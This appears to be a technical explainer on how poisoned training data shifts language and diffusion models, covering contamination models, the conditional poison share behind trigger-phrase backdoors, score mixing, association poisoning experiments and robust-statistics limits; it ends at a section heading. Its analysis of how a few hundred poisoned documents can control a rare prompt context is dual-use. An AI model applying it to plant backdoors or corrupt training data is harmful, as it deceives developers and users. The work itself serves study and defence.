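# Predicting how poisoned training data changes a generative model: the theories and their assumptions

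## What does a theory of poisoned training data try to predict?

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of examples, such as texts or photographs, and produces new ones like them. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a neural network that approximates the probability distribution behind its training data. The model generates a text or an image by drawing a sample from the distribution it has learned. Because the model imitates its data, faults in the data can reappear in its output.

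Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, define data poisoning as injecting crafted malicious samples into a training set to manipulate the model. Training data can also be corrupted by accident. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, mentions errors by data curators alongside attacks, and much of the mathematics is the same for both. A theory of poisoned data starts from a description of the corruption (how much there is, what it consists of, which contexts it appears in) and predicts how the resulting model will differ from one trained on clean data. Theories can reach different answers partly because they measure different kinds of change in the model.

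### How the models learn

Most language models are autoregressive, which means that they produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. They rely on an identity from probability theory. The probability of a whole text equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_L) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

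The network supplies the factors on the right. During training, the loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave it. A token given a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one given 1% has a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss.

*Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) formulates this as minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data distribution and the model. The KL divergence between distributions P and R, written KL(P‖R), is the average of ln(P(x)/R(x)) over samples x from P. If P is a fair coin and R gives heads a probability of 60%, it is about 0.02. The KL divergence between the data and the model equals the average loss minus a constant that depends only on the data, so lowering one lowers the other. KL(P‖R) is infinite whenever R gives zero probability to something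 that P produces. Training by likelihood therefore pushes a model to give some probability to everything in its data, including unwanted content.

Diffusion models, which dominate text-to-image generation, learn to remove noise. Training mixes an image x₀ with random Gaussian noise z to obtain x_t = μ(t)x₀ + σ(t)z, where a larger t means more noise. The network estimates z from x_t and t. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step.

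The score, ∇ₓ ln p(x), links denoising to probability. It is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density, and it points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. For a bell curve with mean zero and variance one, the score at x is −x, so at x = 2 it has length 2 and points back towards the centre. Denoising score matching, the training objective that *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) sets out, recovers the score from only the original images and the noise that training added to them, without a formula for the density. Under squared error, the best estimate of z is the average noise over all the originals that could have produced x_t. Dividing that average by −σ(t) gives exactly the score of the noisy data at x_t. A text-to-image model also receives a caption, so it learns a different score for each caption.

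### Ways to describe the corruption

Let P be the clean distribution, the one that the developer meant the model to learn, and let Q be the poison distribution, from which the corrupted samples come. The poisoned fraction ε is the share of training samples that come from Q. Some papers write ρ or η instead, and work on language models sometimes counts tokens rather than samples. In a dataset of n samples the poison count is m = εn. The distribution of the poisoned dataset is the mixture

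P_ε = (1−ε)P + εQ.

The simplest model of corruption takes this formula literally. Each training sample is drawn independently, from Q with probability ε and from P otherwise, and Q can be any distribution. Statisticians call this Huber contamination, after Peter Huber, who introduced it in 1964. The number of poisoned samples equals εn only on average, but the relative difference is small in large datasets. With a million samples and ε = 0.1%, the expected count is 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 32. It is still useful to distinguish the fraction ε from the count m, since *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) cites evidence that roughly 250 documents can manipulate a language model regardless of the dataset's size.

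In what Kamath calls strong contamination, the adversary inspects n clean samples drawn from P and replaces up to εn of them with anything. This adversary is stronger than the one in Huber's model because it knows the actual samples and can remove good ones. According to *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024), if an algorithm can learn a class of distributions from clean samples, then some algorithm can still learn it after an adversary adds corrupted samples, but this can fail when the adversary removes samples.

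Whether the adversary sees the samples before acting usually matters less. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time have a TV of 0.1. An adversary who can add and remove samples, but must commit before the data is drawn, can replace P with any distribution within a TV of ε. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that any algorithm that withstands this adversary can also withstand one who sees the samples first, if it collects a polynomially larger dataset and runs on a random subsample. Their bound on the dataset size grows with the number of values that the adversary can substitute for a sample. The equivalence can fail for distributions with unbounded support, as *On the Learnability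 of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) shows for an adversary who only adds samples.

Both of these models leave most samples untouched. Corruption can also move every sample a little, as when rounding errors affect a whole dataset or someone slightly alters every image in a collection. TV is a poor measure of such corruption. If every clean value is 0 and the corruption changes each to 0.01, the TV is 1, its maximum, even though each value has barely changed. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the samples of one distribution must move to produce the other, which in this example is 0.01. Liu and Loh (2021), in *Robust W-GAN-Based Estimation Under Wasserstein Contamination*, therefore limit the adversary to a small Wasserstein distance from P. They also call this limit ε, but it is a distance rather than a share of samples.

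In a fourth kind of corruption, which can affect text-to-image models, the texts and images are fine but wrongly paired. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of chandelier pictures captioned "bird", which lead a model to draw chandeliers when a user asks for birds. If the captions of bird and chandelier pictures are swapped, the dataset still contains the same texts and images, so inspecting either set separately reveals nothing. Ding and colleagues use a quantity called Alignment Difficulty to score how hard a dataset's pairs are to learn. Wrong pairing describes what Q contains, and it can be combined with the other models of corruption. The mispaired samples may be mixed in at random, or an adversary may choose them after studying the data.

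Poisoning is different from repeatedly training a model on its own output. Both can badly distort the model's distribution, but in poisoning the corrupted data comes from elsewhere and takes effect in a single round of training.

### Four outcomes a theory may predict

A theory can predict the distance between whole distributions, usually the total variation (TV) distance between P and the distribution the model learns. Statisticians who study robust density estimation try to keep this distance small. It is the most inclusive measure because it bounds the change in the probability of every event.

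Another is clean loss, the average negative log-likelihood of held-out clean data. Its exponential is the perplexity; a perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study the relative increase in perplexity,

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1,

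for pairs of models that share an architecture, a data budget and a training schedule. A rise of 0.05 in clean loss means a Δ of about 5%. Halder and colleagues are explicit that they do not measure the success of a backdoor, in which poisoned samples attach an unwanted behaviour to a particular phrase or pattern, the trigger.

For a backdoor, the outcome to predict is the probability of a given output when the prompt contains a given phrase. That probability depends on the conditional poison share, which is the poisoned share of the training samples that contain the phrase. This can be far larger than ε, the poisoned share of the whole training set.

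A small example shows how much these outcomes can differ. Suppose a training set contains a million documents, 100 of which discuss whether a certain mineral dissolves in water. Of those, 90 say it does and 10 say it does not. Now suppose ε is 0.1% and all 1,000 poisoned documents say the mineral does not dissolve. Suppose also that the model exactly reproduces the proportions in its data.

- The TV between the clean and the poisoned distribution is about 0.001. The event that changes most is "the document says that the mineral does not dissolve", and its probability goes from 0.001% to 0.101%.
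- Clean loss rises by about 0.001 per document, because the poison takes up a thousandth of the probability that clean documents had before.
- Among documents about the mineral, about 1,000 in 1,100 are now poisoned, a conditional poison share of 91%. The probability of "yes" falls from 90% to about 8%.

If the same 1,000 poisoned documents covered all topics in their usual proportions, an average of 0.1 documents would be about the mineral, and the probability of "yes" would stay just under 90%. In both cases, the poisoned fraction is the same and the TV is at most 0.001. A theory whose only input is ε can bound the TV, but it cannot predict whether the answer about the mineral reverses.

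The last of the four is the association between two features, which can change while both features remain as common as before. Suppose half the people in a set of portraits wear glasses, half smile, and the two are unrelated, so that each of the four combinations makes up 25%. Corruption then raises "both" and "neither" to 35% each and lowers the other two to 15% each. Half the people still wear glasses and half still smile, but the correlation between the two has risen from 0 to 0.4. Mohus and colleagues proved that changes of this form always preserve each feature's frequency and always create an association when the features start out independent. They then trained two image generators on altered collections of faces and of food pictures. The associations in the output shifted markedly, while a standard score of image quality stayed similar.

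The corruption in the portrait example has a TV of 0.2, which is not small, and comparing all four combinations would expose it at once. But it is hard for a defender to know which pair of features to compare, because a dataset with 1,000 recognisable features has nearly 500,000 pairs, and the corruption may involve features that nobody has labelled.

### Assumptions that recur

The mineral example assumed that the model copies its data exactly, which no real model does. Theories of poisoning rely on different idealisations, five of which come up repeatedly.

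- Independent samples: every training sample is a separate draw from one distribution. Baptista and colleagues make this assumption and say plainly that practice violates it, because developers filter web data, remove duplicates and rebalance sources with an eye to the dataset as a whole.
- Enough data: n is so large that frequencies in the dataset match the probabilities in P_ε. This can hold for the dataset overall and fail in a rare context. With only 100 relevant documents, an underlying rate of 90% comes with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.
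- Enough capacity: the network is able to represent the distribution that it should learn. Ding and colleagues drop this assumption, and their explanation of why poisoned image models fail depends on doing so.
- Training that reaches the optimum: the procedure finds the parameters with the lowest loss. Liu and Loh rely on this for their estimator, while conceding that nobody can guarantee it for neural networks. Real training runs also stop after a set budget, whether or not the loss has settled.
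- A fixed Q: the poison distribution stays the same as ε, n or the clean samples vary. An adversary who inspects the data before choosing the poison breaks this assumption. Halder and colleagues also relax it in part of their theory, where Q changes with ε.

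## What does a model learn if it copies its poisoned training data exactly?

A faithful learner is an idealised model whose output has the same distribution as its training data, including the poison. It produces each kind of text or image as often as the data contains it, but does not memorise particular ones. The idealisation assumes independent training samples, unlimited data and capacity, and training that reaches the optimum. These assumptions allow exact calculations that serve as a baseline for judging real models.

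A model that minimizes its expected loss copies the poisoned training distribution P_ε exactly. If the model's distribution is R, its expected loss is KL(P_ε‖R) plus the entropy of the training data, which doesn't depend on R. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when R = P_ε, so the loss is lowest there. The loss depends on P only through P_ε, because it weights each poisoned sample the same as a clean one.

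### The overall shift is small

For any event A, the definition of the mixture gives

P_ε(A) − P(A) = ε(Q(A) − P(A)).

The total variation distance is the largest such difference, so TV(P_ε, P) = ε·TV(P, Q), which is at most ε. With 1% poison, no event's probability changes by more than one percentage point.

A model that copies its poisoned training data exactly keeps nearly all of its clean behaviour and adds the poisoned behaviour to it. Since P_ε(A) is at least (1−ε)P(A), when ε is 1% the probability of any event falls by at most 1% of its clean value. The relative increase has no upper limit. If an event has a probability of one in a million under P and is certain under Q, its probability rises to about 1%, a ten-thousandfold increase.

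The same inequality limits the rise in clean loss. That rise equals KL(P‖P_ε), because the entropy of P appears in both models' losses and cancels. At every x, P_ε(x) ≥ (1−ε)P(x), so ln(P(x)/P_ε(x)) is at most −ln(1−ε). Averaging over clean samples gives

KL(P‖P_ε) ≤ −ln(1−ε),

or 0.01005 for 1% poison. Nielsen (2019), in *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, proved a looser bound, ln(1/(ε(1−ε))), that covers any two mixtures of P and Q. It comes to 4.6 at the same ε. The bound here is much tighter because one of the two distributions is P itself.

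When Q produces nothing that P can produce, P_ε(x) equals (1−ε)P(x) for every clean sample, so the loss per clean sample rises by exactly −ln(1−ε), or about ε for small ε. If the samples are documents of 1,000 tokens, a 1% share of poisoned documents adds only about 0.00001 to the loss per token, because a document's opening words usually show whether it is clean and the loss on later tokens doesn't rise. If a real model's perplexity on clean text rises by several percent after a developer adds 1% of separate poisoned documents, exact copying cannot be the reason.

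The rise is smaller still when the poison resembles clean data. Let r(x) = Q(x)/P(x), and suppose that Q produces only things that P can also produce. Then P_ε(x)/P(x) = 1 + ε(r(x) − 1). Writing E_P for the average over clean samples and expanding the logarithm for small ε,

KL(P‖P_ε) = −E_P[ln(1 + ε(r − 1))] ≈ −ε·E_P[r − 1] + (ε²/2)·E_P[(r − 1)²].

The average of r over P is the total probability of Q, which is 1, so the term linear in ε is zero. The average in the last term is the chi-squared divergence, χ²(Q‖P). When this divergence is finite, the rise in clean loss is about (ε²/2)·χ²(Q‖P).

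For example, let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that always lands heads. Then χ²(Q‖P) is 1, and 1% poison raises the clean loss by 0.00005. The same amount of poison from outside the support of P (the set of things P can produce) would raise it 200 times as much. If only part of the poison lies outside the support, the increase again includes a term in ε, proportional to that part.

The squared formula is accurate only when ε·r is small, so it fails for poison that is very rare in clean data. Suppose Q always produces one text, which has a probability of one in a million under P. Then χ²(Q‖P) is about a million, and for ε = 0.1% the formula gives a rise of 0.5, far above the upper bound of 0.001. The true rise is 0.00099. Once the poisoned copies of a text greatly outnumber the clean ones, the clean loss rises by almost as much as if the text had never occurred in clean data.

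### The shift in a particular context can be large

A user gives the model a context, such as a prompt, and sees what follows. Let P(c) and Q(c) be the probabilities that a clean and a poisoned sample contain the context c. Among n training samples, about εn·Q(c) poisoned ones and (1−ε)n·P(c) clean ones contain it. The conditional poison share is therefore

s(c) = εQ(c) / ((1−ε)P(c) + εQ(c)).

Given c, a faithful learner continues as the poisoned samples do with probability s(c), and as the clean samples do otherwise. The TV distance between its continuations and a clean model's is therefore s(c) times the TV distance between poisoned and clean continuations, which is the earlier identity with s(c) in place of ε.

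If 250 documents in a dataset of 100 million are poisoned, ε is 0.00025%. If all 250 contain a certain phrase, the poisoned share of documents with that phrase depends on how common the phrase is in clean documents.

| Clean documents with the phrase | Poisoned documents with the phrase | Conditional poison share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 0.025% |

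The TV between P_ε and P is at most 0.00025% in every row.

The table also shows that the size of the dataset matters only if clean text contains the phrase. If a developer collects ten times as much clean text from the same sources, 1,000 clean documents with the phrase become 10,000, and the share falls from 20% to 2.4%. If clean text never contains the phrase, the share stays at 100% however much the developer adds. Faithful learning is therefore one possible reason why a fixed count of poisoned documents could work at any dataset size, as the finding that Mohus and colleagues cite suggests. Experiments with triggers are needed to test whether real models behave this way.

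A language model conditions on the whole prompt, so every part of the prompt is evidence about whether the document is poisoned. The prior odds that a document is poisoned are ε/(1−ε), here about 1 to 400,000. Each new token multiplies the odds by its probability in poisoned text divided by its probability in clean text, given the preceding tokens. A phrase that occurs in every poisoned document and in 1,000 of 100 million clean ones is 100,000 times as common in the poisoned documents, which raises the odds to 1 to 4, the 20% in the table. Sentences that are typical of clean documents and absent from poisoned ones lower the odds again.

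Many prompts never occur in either the clean or the poisoned documents. P_ε then assigns the prompt a probability of zero, so the conditional distribution is undefined. A real network still answers by generalising from similar text, and the baseline cannot predict that answer.

### Diffusion models average two scores

The same formula governs image generation. Training adds noise to each image in the same way whether the image is clean or poisoned, so noise does not change the proportions of the mixture. If P_t and Q_t are the clean and poison distributions at noise level t, the noisy training images follow (1−ε)P_t + εQ_t. Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives the score that a faithful learner acquires:

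∇ ln P_ε,t(x) = (1 − s_t(x))·∇ ln P_t(x) + s_t(x)·∇ ln Q_t(x),

s_t(x) = εQ_t(x) / ((1−ε)P_t(x) + εQ_t(x)).

The weight s_t(x) is the conditional poison share when the context is a noisy image x. In a text-to-image model, the caption is also part of the context, and the poison share for that caption replaces ε.

At high noise, clean and poisoned images look alike, so s_t(x) is close to ε everywhere and the poison barely changes the score. As the noise falls, the two distributions separate, and s_t(x) approaches 0 near clean images and 1 near poisoned ones. If the scores are exact, a fraction ε of generated images come from Q.

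*Convergence of score-based generative modeling for general data distributions* (Lee, Lu and Tan, 2022) bounds how much a score can change when the data changes. If the poisoned distribution P_ε mixes clean data P with a fraction ε of poison Q, then χ²(P_ε‖P) = ε²·χ²(Q‖P). When this value is at most 1, the paper's lemma limits the average squared difference between the clean and poisoned scores to the order of ε·√χ²(Q‖P)·d/σ², ignoring a logarithmic term, where d is the number of dimensions and σ² is the variance of the noise. The bound shrinks in proportion to the poisoned fraction and is loosest for images with little noise.

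Training must also get the proportions right, but the score at low noise contains little information about them. Let P be a bell curve centred on 0 and Q one centred on 10, both with variance 1. Without noise, s(x) reaches 50% at x = 5.46 when ε is 1% and at x = 5.22 when ε is 10%. The two scores differ noticeably only around these points, and a clean sample lands beyond 5.2 about once in ten million draws. A model trained only on noiseless scores could therefore hardly distinguish 1% poison from 10%. When the supports are fully separate, it cannot distinguish them at all, as *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) points out.

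Diffusion models largely avoid this problem because they learn scores at many noise levels. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, showed that the scores carry information about the proportions mainly at intermediate noise levels, where the components overlap and their scores still differ. They defined a sensitivity index such that the squared error in the learned proportion is at most the score-matching loss divided by the index. For mixtures of Gaussians in any number of dimensions, they proved a lower bound on the index, so a low loss guarantees nearly correct proportions.

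The guarantee depends on the noise schedule, which sets how much training happens at each noise level. In experiments on benchmark data, Dennehy and colleagues found that some schedules lower the index and make the model overproduce one component. No single noise level suits every pair of distributions. For the related problem of mixtures of linear regressions, *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) proved that the training signal about the proportions vanishes if the components move apart while the noise stays fixed. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) also warns that the learned proportions can be wrong at noise levels where the supports remain disconnected. A real diffusion model may therefore learn what the poison looks like but produce it at a rate above or below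 ε.

### Training error adds to the shift

A trained network only approximates the mixture's score. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) works out how such errors carry over to the output. The paper studies repeated retraining, in which the contaminant is an earlier model's output, but its bounds for a single round of training do not depend on where the contaminant comes from.

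Let M be the distribution that the trained model actually produces. Let E be the squared error of its score, accumulated over all noise levels and averaged over the paths that the model follows while generating. Then KL(M‖P_ε) ≤ E/2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, states that the TV is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Adding the shift from the poison itself gives

TV(M, P) ≤ ε·TV(P, Q) + √E/2.

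With 1% poison, the first term is at most 0.01. If E is 0.01, the second term is 0.05, five times that maximum. Comparing whole distributions may therefore not distinguish the poison's effect from ordinary training error, even when poison makes up most of the training data for some rare context.

Khelifa and colleagues also proved a lower bound. When the errors are small, χ²(M‖P_ε) lies roughly between ηE/4 and 4E, where E is now averaged over the paths an exact score would produce. The coefficient η, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error that remains in finished samples, since errors can cancel during generation. In tests on a dataset of small images, errors that varied with the image affected finished samples more than errors that varied only with the noise level. On a ten-dimensional mixture of five Gaussians, the measured divergences stayed within the bounds after the first round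 of retraining. The theory leaves out the error from generating in a finite number of steps, and in the worst case the number of samples needed for a small E grows exponentially with the dimension.

These bounds limit how far M can be from P_ε, but not in which direction. Training error can move M further from P, or back towards it if the network learns the poisoned part badly.

### An experimental check: associations between features

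The experiments of Mohus and colleagues test how closely generators copy a change whose size in the training data is known. Their theorems describe the data. Take two yes-or-no features with frequencies u and v, and alter the data as in the portrait example: the shares of samples with both features and with neither rise by x each, and the other two fall by x each. If the features were independent before, their correlation becomes

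x / √(u(1−u)·v(1−v)).

The correlation grows linearly with x. Mutual information, which measures how much one feature reveals about the other, increases whether x is positive or negative. If the features are already associated, some value of x removes the association entirely, so this kind of corruption can also erase a real pattern. For continuous features, the theorems guarantee that correlation rises, but not that mutual information does.

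This corruption replaces samples instead of adding them, so the result is not P_ε, but a faithful learner still copies it. The TV distance between the corrupted and clean data is 2x. When features are rare, a small TV distance is enough to create a strong association. Suppose two features each occur in 1% of pictures, independently. With x = 0.5%, the TV distance is 1% and the correlation is about 0.5. The share of pictures with the first feature that also have the second rises from 1% to 51%.

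The experiments used 64-by-64-pixel pictures of faces and food. The generators were a diffusion model and a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. The team trained ten models with different random seeds for each setting and used automatic classifiers to detect the features in the generated images. The table gives the average correlations.

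| Features | Generator | Clean training data | Altered training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth, lipstick | GAN | 0.131 | 0.483 |
| Open mouth, lipstick | Diffusion | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| High cheekbones, male | GAN | −0.135 | 0.440 |
| High cheekbones, male | Diffusion | −0.063 | 0.161 |
| Olive oil, eggs | GAN | −0.143 | −0.117 |
| Vanilla extract, baking soda | GAN | 0.000 | 0.275 |

All six correlations moved in the predicted direction by a statistically significant amount, and the frequencies of the individual features did not change significantly. The diffusion model's image quality score did not change significantly either, but the GAN's score on faces was significantly worse after both alterations. Correlations between average colours changed less reliably. In the GAN, only one of six changes was significant at the 5% level, and in the diffusion model, an alteration meant to strengthen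 the correlation between green and blue slightly weakened it.

In the paper's worked example for cheekbones and male, replacing 58% of the training images raises the correlation between the two attributes in the data from about −0.25 to about 0.94. If the models were trained on data with this full shift, the GAN reproduced about half of it and the diffusion model about a fifth. A separate test on open mouths and lipstick varied the share of the data that the adversary controlled. The GAN's correlation rose steadily with that share and differed significantly from that of clean models once the share exceeded 10%.

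Mohus and colleagues attribute the weaker shift in the output to imperfect learning and classifier mistakes. The weakening does not seem specific to poison, because the clean models also reproduced only part of the original correlation of −0.25, about half for the GAN and a quarter for the diffusion model. Classifier mistakes alone do not easily explain such a large difference between the generators, since the same classifiers judged both. For associations, the faithful learner therefore predicted the direction of the change correctly but overestimated its size.

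### A model that is too simple can change far more

Limited capacity can also make the baseline far too optimistic. Suppose 99% of the training data comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), and 1% comes from N(100,1). A model that copied this data exactly would produce values near 0 99% of the time and near 100 otherwise, and its TV distance from the clean distribution would be at most 0.01.

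Now let the model be a single Gaussian, which has only a mean and a variance to adjust. Maximum likelihood sets both equal to those of the training data:

mean = 0.99·0 + 0.01·100 = 1

variance = 1 + 0.99·0.01·100² = 100

The fitted curve has a standard deviation of 10, compared with 1 for the clean data. Values between −2 and 2 make up 95% of the clean data but only 16% of the model's output. The TV between the model and the clean distribution is about 0.80, eighty times the poisoned fraction. Clean loss rises by 1.81, about 180 times the limit for a faithful learner. The model has not learned the poison either. The poison value of 100 is almost ten standard deviations from the model's mean, so the model practically never produces it.

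This outcome minimizes the training loss. Under N(0,1), a sample at 100 has a loss of about 5,000, so if 1% of the samples were at 100, the average loss would be 51. Widening the curve lowers the average to 3.7, but it fits the clean samples worse, because a single Gaussian cannot assign probability to both groups without covering the empty region between them. A model made of two Gaussians could represent the mixture exactly and would again behave as a faithful learner.

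Diffusion models have this limitation too. If the denoising network could compute only linear functions of the noisy input, its best estimate at every noise level would be the same as for data from a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 100, and the model would generate samples from that same wide curve. Real networks can represent far more distributions than this, but not all of them.

When the model has limited capacity, the damage also depends on where the poison lies. If the poison is centred at a distance D, the fitted variance is 1 + 0.0099·D², which grows without limit as D increases, even though ε stays at 1%. The damage is partly due to the fitting method. When the poison is far enough away to move the mean by 1, the median, a robust estimator of the centre, moves by only about 0.013.

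## How much of the shift could any training method avoid?

Robust statistics studies methods, such as the median, whose errors stay small when part of the data is corrupt. It also establishes limits that no method can beat. The main limits assume Huber contamination, in which the poison can come from any distribution Q.

### Poison can make two clean distributions look the same

If two clean distributions P₁ and P₂ are within total variation distance ε/(1−ε) of each other, an adversary can choose poison for each so that both produce the same training distribution.

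Take first the case where the distance, δ, equals ε/(1−ε). In some places p₂ is higher than p₁, and the total excess is δ. In other places p₁ is higher, again by a total of δ. Let Q₁ be the excess of p₂ over p₁, divided by δ so that it sums to 1, and let Q₂ be the excess of p₁ over p₂, also divided by δ. Since ε/δ = 1−ε, poisoning P₁ with Q₁ gives

(1−ε)p₁ + εq₁ = (1−ε)·[p₁ + max(p₂ − p₁, 0)] = (1−ε)·max(p₁, p₂).

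The right-hand side is symmetric in P₁ and P₂, so poisoning P₂ with Q₂ gives the same mixture. If δ is smaller than ε/(1−ε), the adversary needs only part of the poison to cancel the difference and can draw the rest from any distribution, provided it is the same one in both cases.

For example, if 1% of the data is poison, a fair coin produces 50.5% heads when the poison is all heads. A coin that lands heads 51.01% of the time produces the same percentage when the poison is all tails. Any method must give the same answer for both, so in one case it is wrong by at least half a percentage point, however much data it has.

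The argument also gives an exact limit on how accurately any method can estimate the centre of a bell curve. Two bell curves with variance 1 whose means are 0.0253 apart have a TV of 0.0101, so with 1% poison every method can be wrong by at least 0.0127, half the distance between the means. With unlimited data, 1% poison can move the median by at most the same amount, so no method has a better worst case than the median in one dimension.

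### The price of robustness

Let Θ be the family of distributions that might be the clean one. Statisticians judge a method by its worst expected loss over every P in Θ and every Q. The minimax risk R(ε) is the lowest worst-case loss that any method can achieve. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, give its general rate as

R(ε) ≍ R(0) ∨ ω(ε, Θ),

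where ≍ means "equal up to a constant factor" and ∨ means "the larger of the two". R(0) is the risk without poison, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. The other term is the modulus of continuity,

ω(ε, Θ) = sup { L(P₁, P₂) : TV(P₁, P₂) ≤ ε/(1−ε), with P₁ and P₂ in Θ },

where L is the loss from answering P₁ when the truth is P₂. It is the largest mistake that the adversary can force by making two members of Θ look the same, and it does not depend on n.

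For the mean of a Gaussian in p dimensions with known variance, the rate for the squared error is the larger of p/n and ε². With 100 dimensions and a million samples, the two terms are equal at ε = 1%, so 10,000 poisoned samples add no more error, up to constants, than ordinary sampling does. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015), an earlier paper by the same three statisticians, defines this crossing point for any problem and proves that no method can beat the general rate.

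It is harder to show that some method achieves the rate. Chen and colleagues show this for the squared TV distance, where ω is about ε². Their method compares candidate distributions in pairs. For each pair, it finds the event whose probability differs most between the two candidates, measures how often that event occurs in the data, and selects the candidate whose predicted frequency is closer. The estimate is the candidate that wins the most comparisons. Poison can shift the frequency of an event by at most about ε, whereas a single extreme sample can reverse a comparison of likelihoods. If the TV distance between two candidates is 0.1 and ε is 1%, then with 10,000 samples the chance of selecting the wrong one is below one in a trillion. The method does not require ε as an input, but it is impractical because it must compare every pair in a list of candidates that covers the whole family.

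Liu and Neykov (2025), in *Robust density estimation over star-shaped density classes*, do not see how to prove that this theory's general formula for R(0) is a lower bound as well as an upper bound. Their objection does not affect ω, and it matters little for smooth densities, whose clean rates are classical results.

### A single point is easier to corrupt than the whole density

Many distributions do not belong to a family with a few parameters. Statisticians then often assume only that the density is smooth, to a degree β. With β = 1, its slope has a fixed limit, and larger values mean smoother curves. For a density on an interval, Chen and colleagues found that the squared L1 error has the minimax rate

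n^(−2β/(2β+1)) ∨ ε².

The L1 error is the total area between the estimated and the true curve, which is twice the TV. Liu and Gao (2018), in *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data*, studied the squared error of the density at one chosen point and found

n^(−2β/(2β+1)) ∨ ε^(2β/(β+1)).

The clean term is the same overall and at a single point, but the poison term differs. For β = 1 and a million samples, ignoring constants, the clean term is 0.0001. The overall poison term, ε², reaches this value at ε = 1%, or 10,000 poisoned samples. At a single point, the poison term is ε, which reaches it at 0.01%, or 100 poisoned samples.

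The difference comes from how tall a bump the adversary can hide. If the slope is at most 1, a bump of height h must be at least about h wide, so its area is at least about h². Poisoning a fraction ε of the data can hide a bump with an area of about ε, and so a height of about √ε. With 1% poison, the whole curve is uncertain by an area of about 0.01, but its height at the chosen point is uncertain by about 0.1.

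A standard density estimator counts the samples in a small window around the point. The poisoned samples can all fall inside that window, and Liu and Gao showed that the best defence is to widen it, which dilutes the poison but blurs real detail. In the example with a million samples, the best width is about 0.01 without poison and 0.1 with 1% poison.

If the poison must have a smooth density, it cannot concentrate in one place. The pointwise error is then at most of order n^(−2β/(2β+1)) ∨ ε², and the number of tolerable samples returns to about 10,000.

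Uppal, Singh and Póczos (2020), in *Robust Density Estimation under Besov IPMs*, put many kinds of error into one framework. An integral probability metric (IPM) is the largest difference between a test function's averages under two distributions, taken over a chosen set of test functions. Test functions that can take any value between 0 and 1 give the TV, and those with a limited slope give the Wasserstein distance. Uppal and colleagues derive rates for test functions from Besov spaces, which classify functions by smoothness. A narrow spike of poison hardly changes the average of a smooth function, so concentrated poison adds less error when the test functions are smooth.

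The table gives the unsquared errors for β = 1 in one dimension with a million samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A cumulative probability is the probability that the value is at most a given number a.

| Quantity to estimate | Error without poison | Error due to poison | Poisoned samples that leave the rate intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole density (L1) | 0.01 | ε | 10,000 |
| All cumulative probabilities | 0.001 | ε | 1,000 |
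| Density at one point | 0.01 | √ε | 100 |

In the last column, cumulative probabilities tolerate fewer poisoned samples than the whole density only because their clean error is smaller, so less poison is needed to make a noticeable difference. The column therefore does not rank the quantities by harm.

Other measures of overall error can also be sensitive to spikes. Liu and Neykov use the squared L2 error, which squares the gap between the curves before adding it up. Their adversary can replace a fixed share of the samples after seeing them. For some families, such as densities that only rise, the poison term is ε instead of ε². Their example compares a flat density with one that is half as high on one strip of width ε/2 and 1.5 times as high on another. With ε = 1%, the TV between the two is 0.0025, but the L2 error, the square root of the squared error, is 0.05.

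A user who asks one question also depends on a small part of the distribution. In the mineral example, the poisoned dataset holds about 1,100 documents on whether the mineral dissolves, and 90 of them say it does. Suppose a developer knows that 1,000 documents in the dataset are poisoned, but not which ones. If all 1,000 deny that the mineral dissolves, 90% of the clean documents on this question say it does. If the poisoned documents are all about other topics, the share is 8%, and if they include the 90 that say it dissolves, the share is zero. The clean share could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 90%, and no training method can determine it without outside information, such as which sources to trust.

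If a fraction ε of the training samples is poisoned and a fraction q contains a particular context, poison may account for up to ε/q of the samples with that context, or all of them when q is at most ε. A method can therefore be nearly optimal for the whole distribution and still offer no protection in a rare context.

The pointwise problem is even harder when the amount of poison is unknown. Liu and Gao proved that if only the poison fraction ε or only the smoothness β is unknown, the guaranteed error grows by only a logarithmic factor. If both are unknown, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks as a power of n and ε for every degree of smoothness, because a spike in the data could be poison on a smooth density or a real feature of a rougher one.

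### How generative adversarial networks became robust estimators

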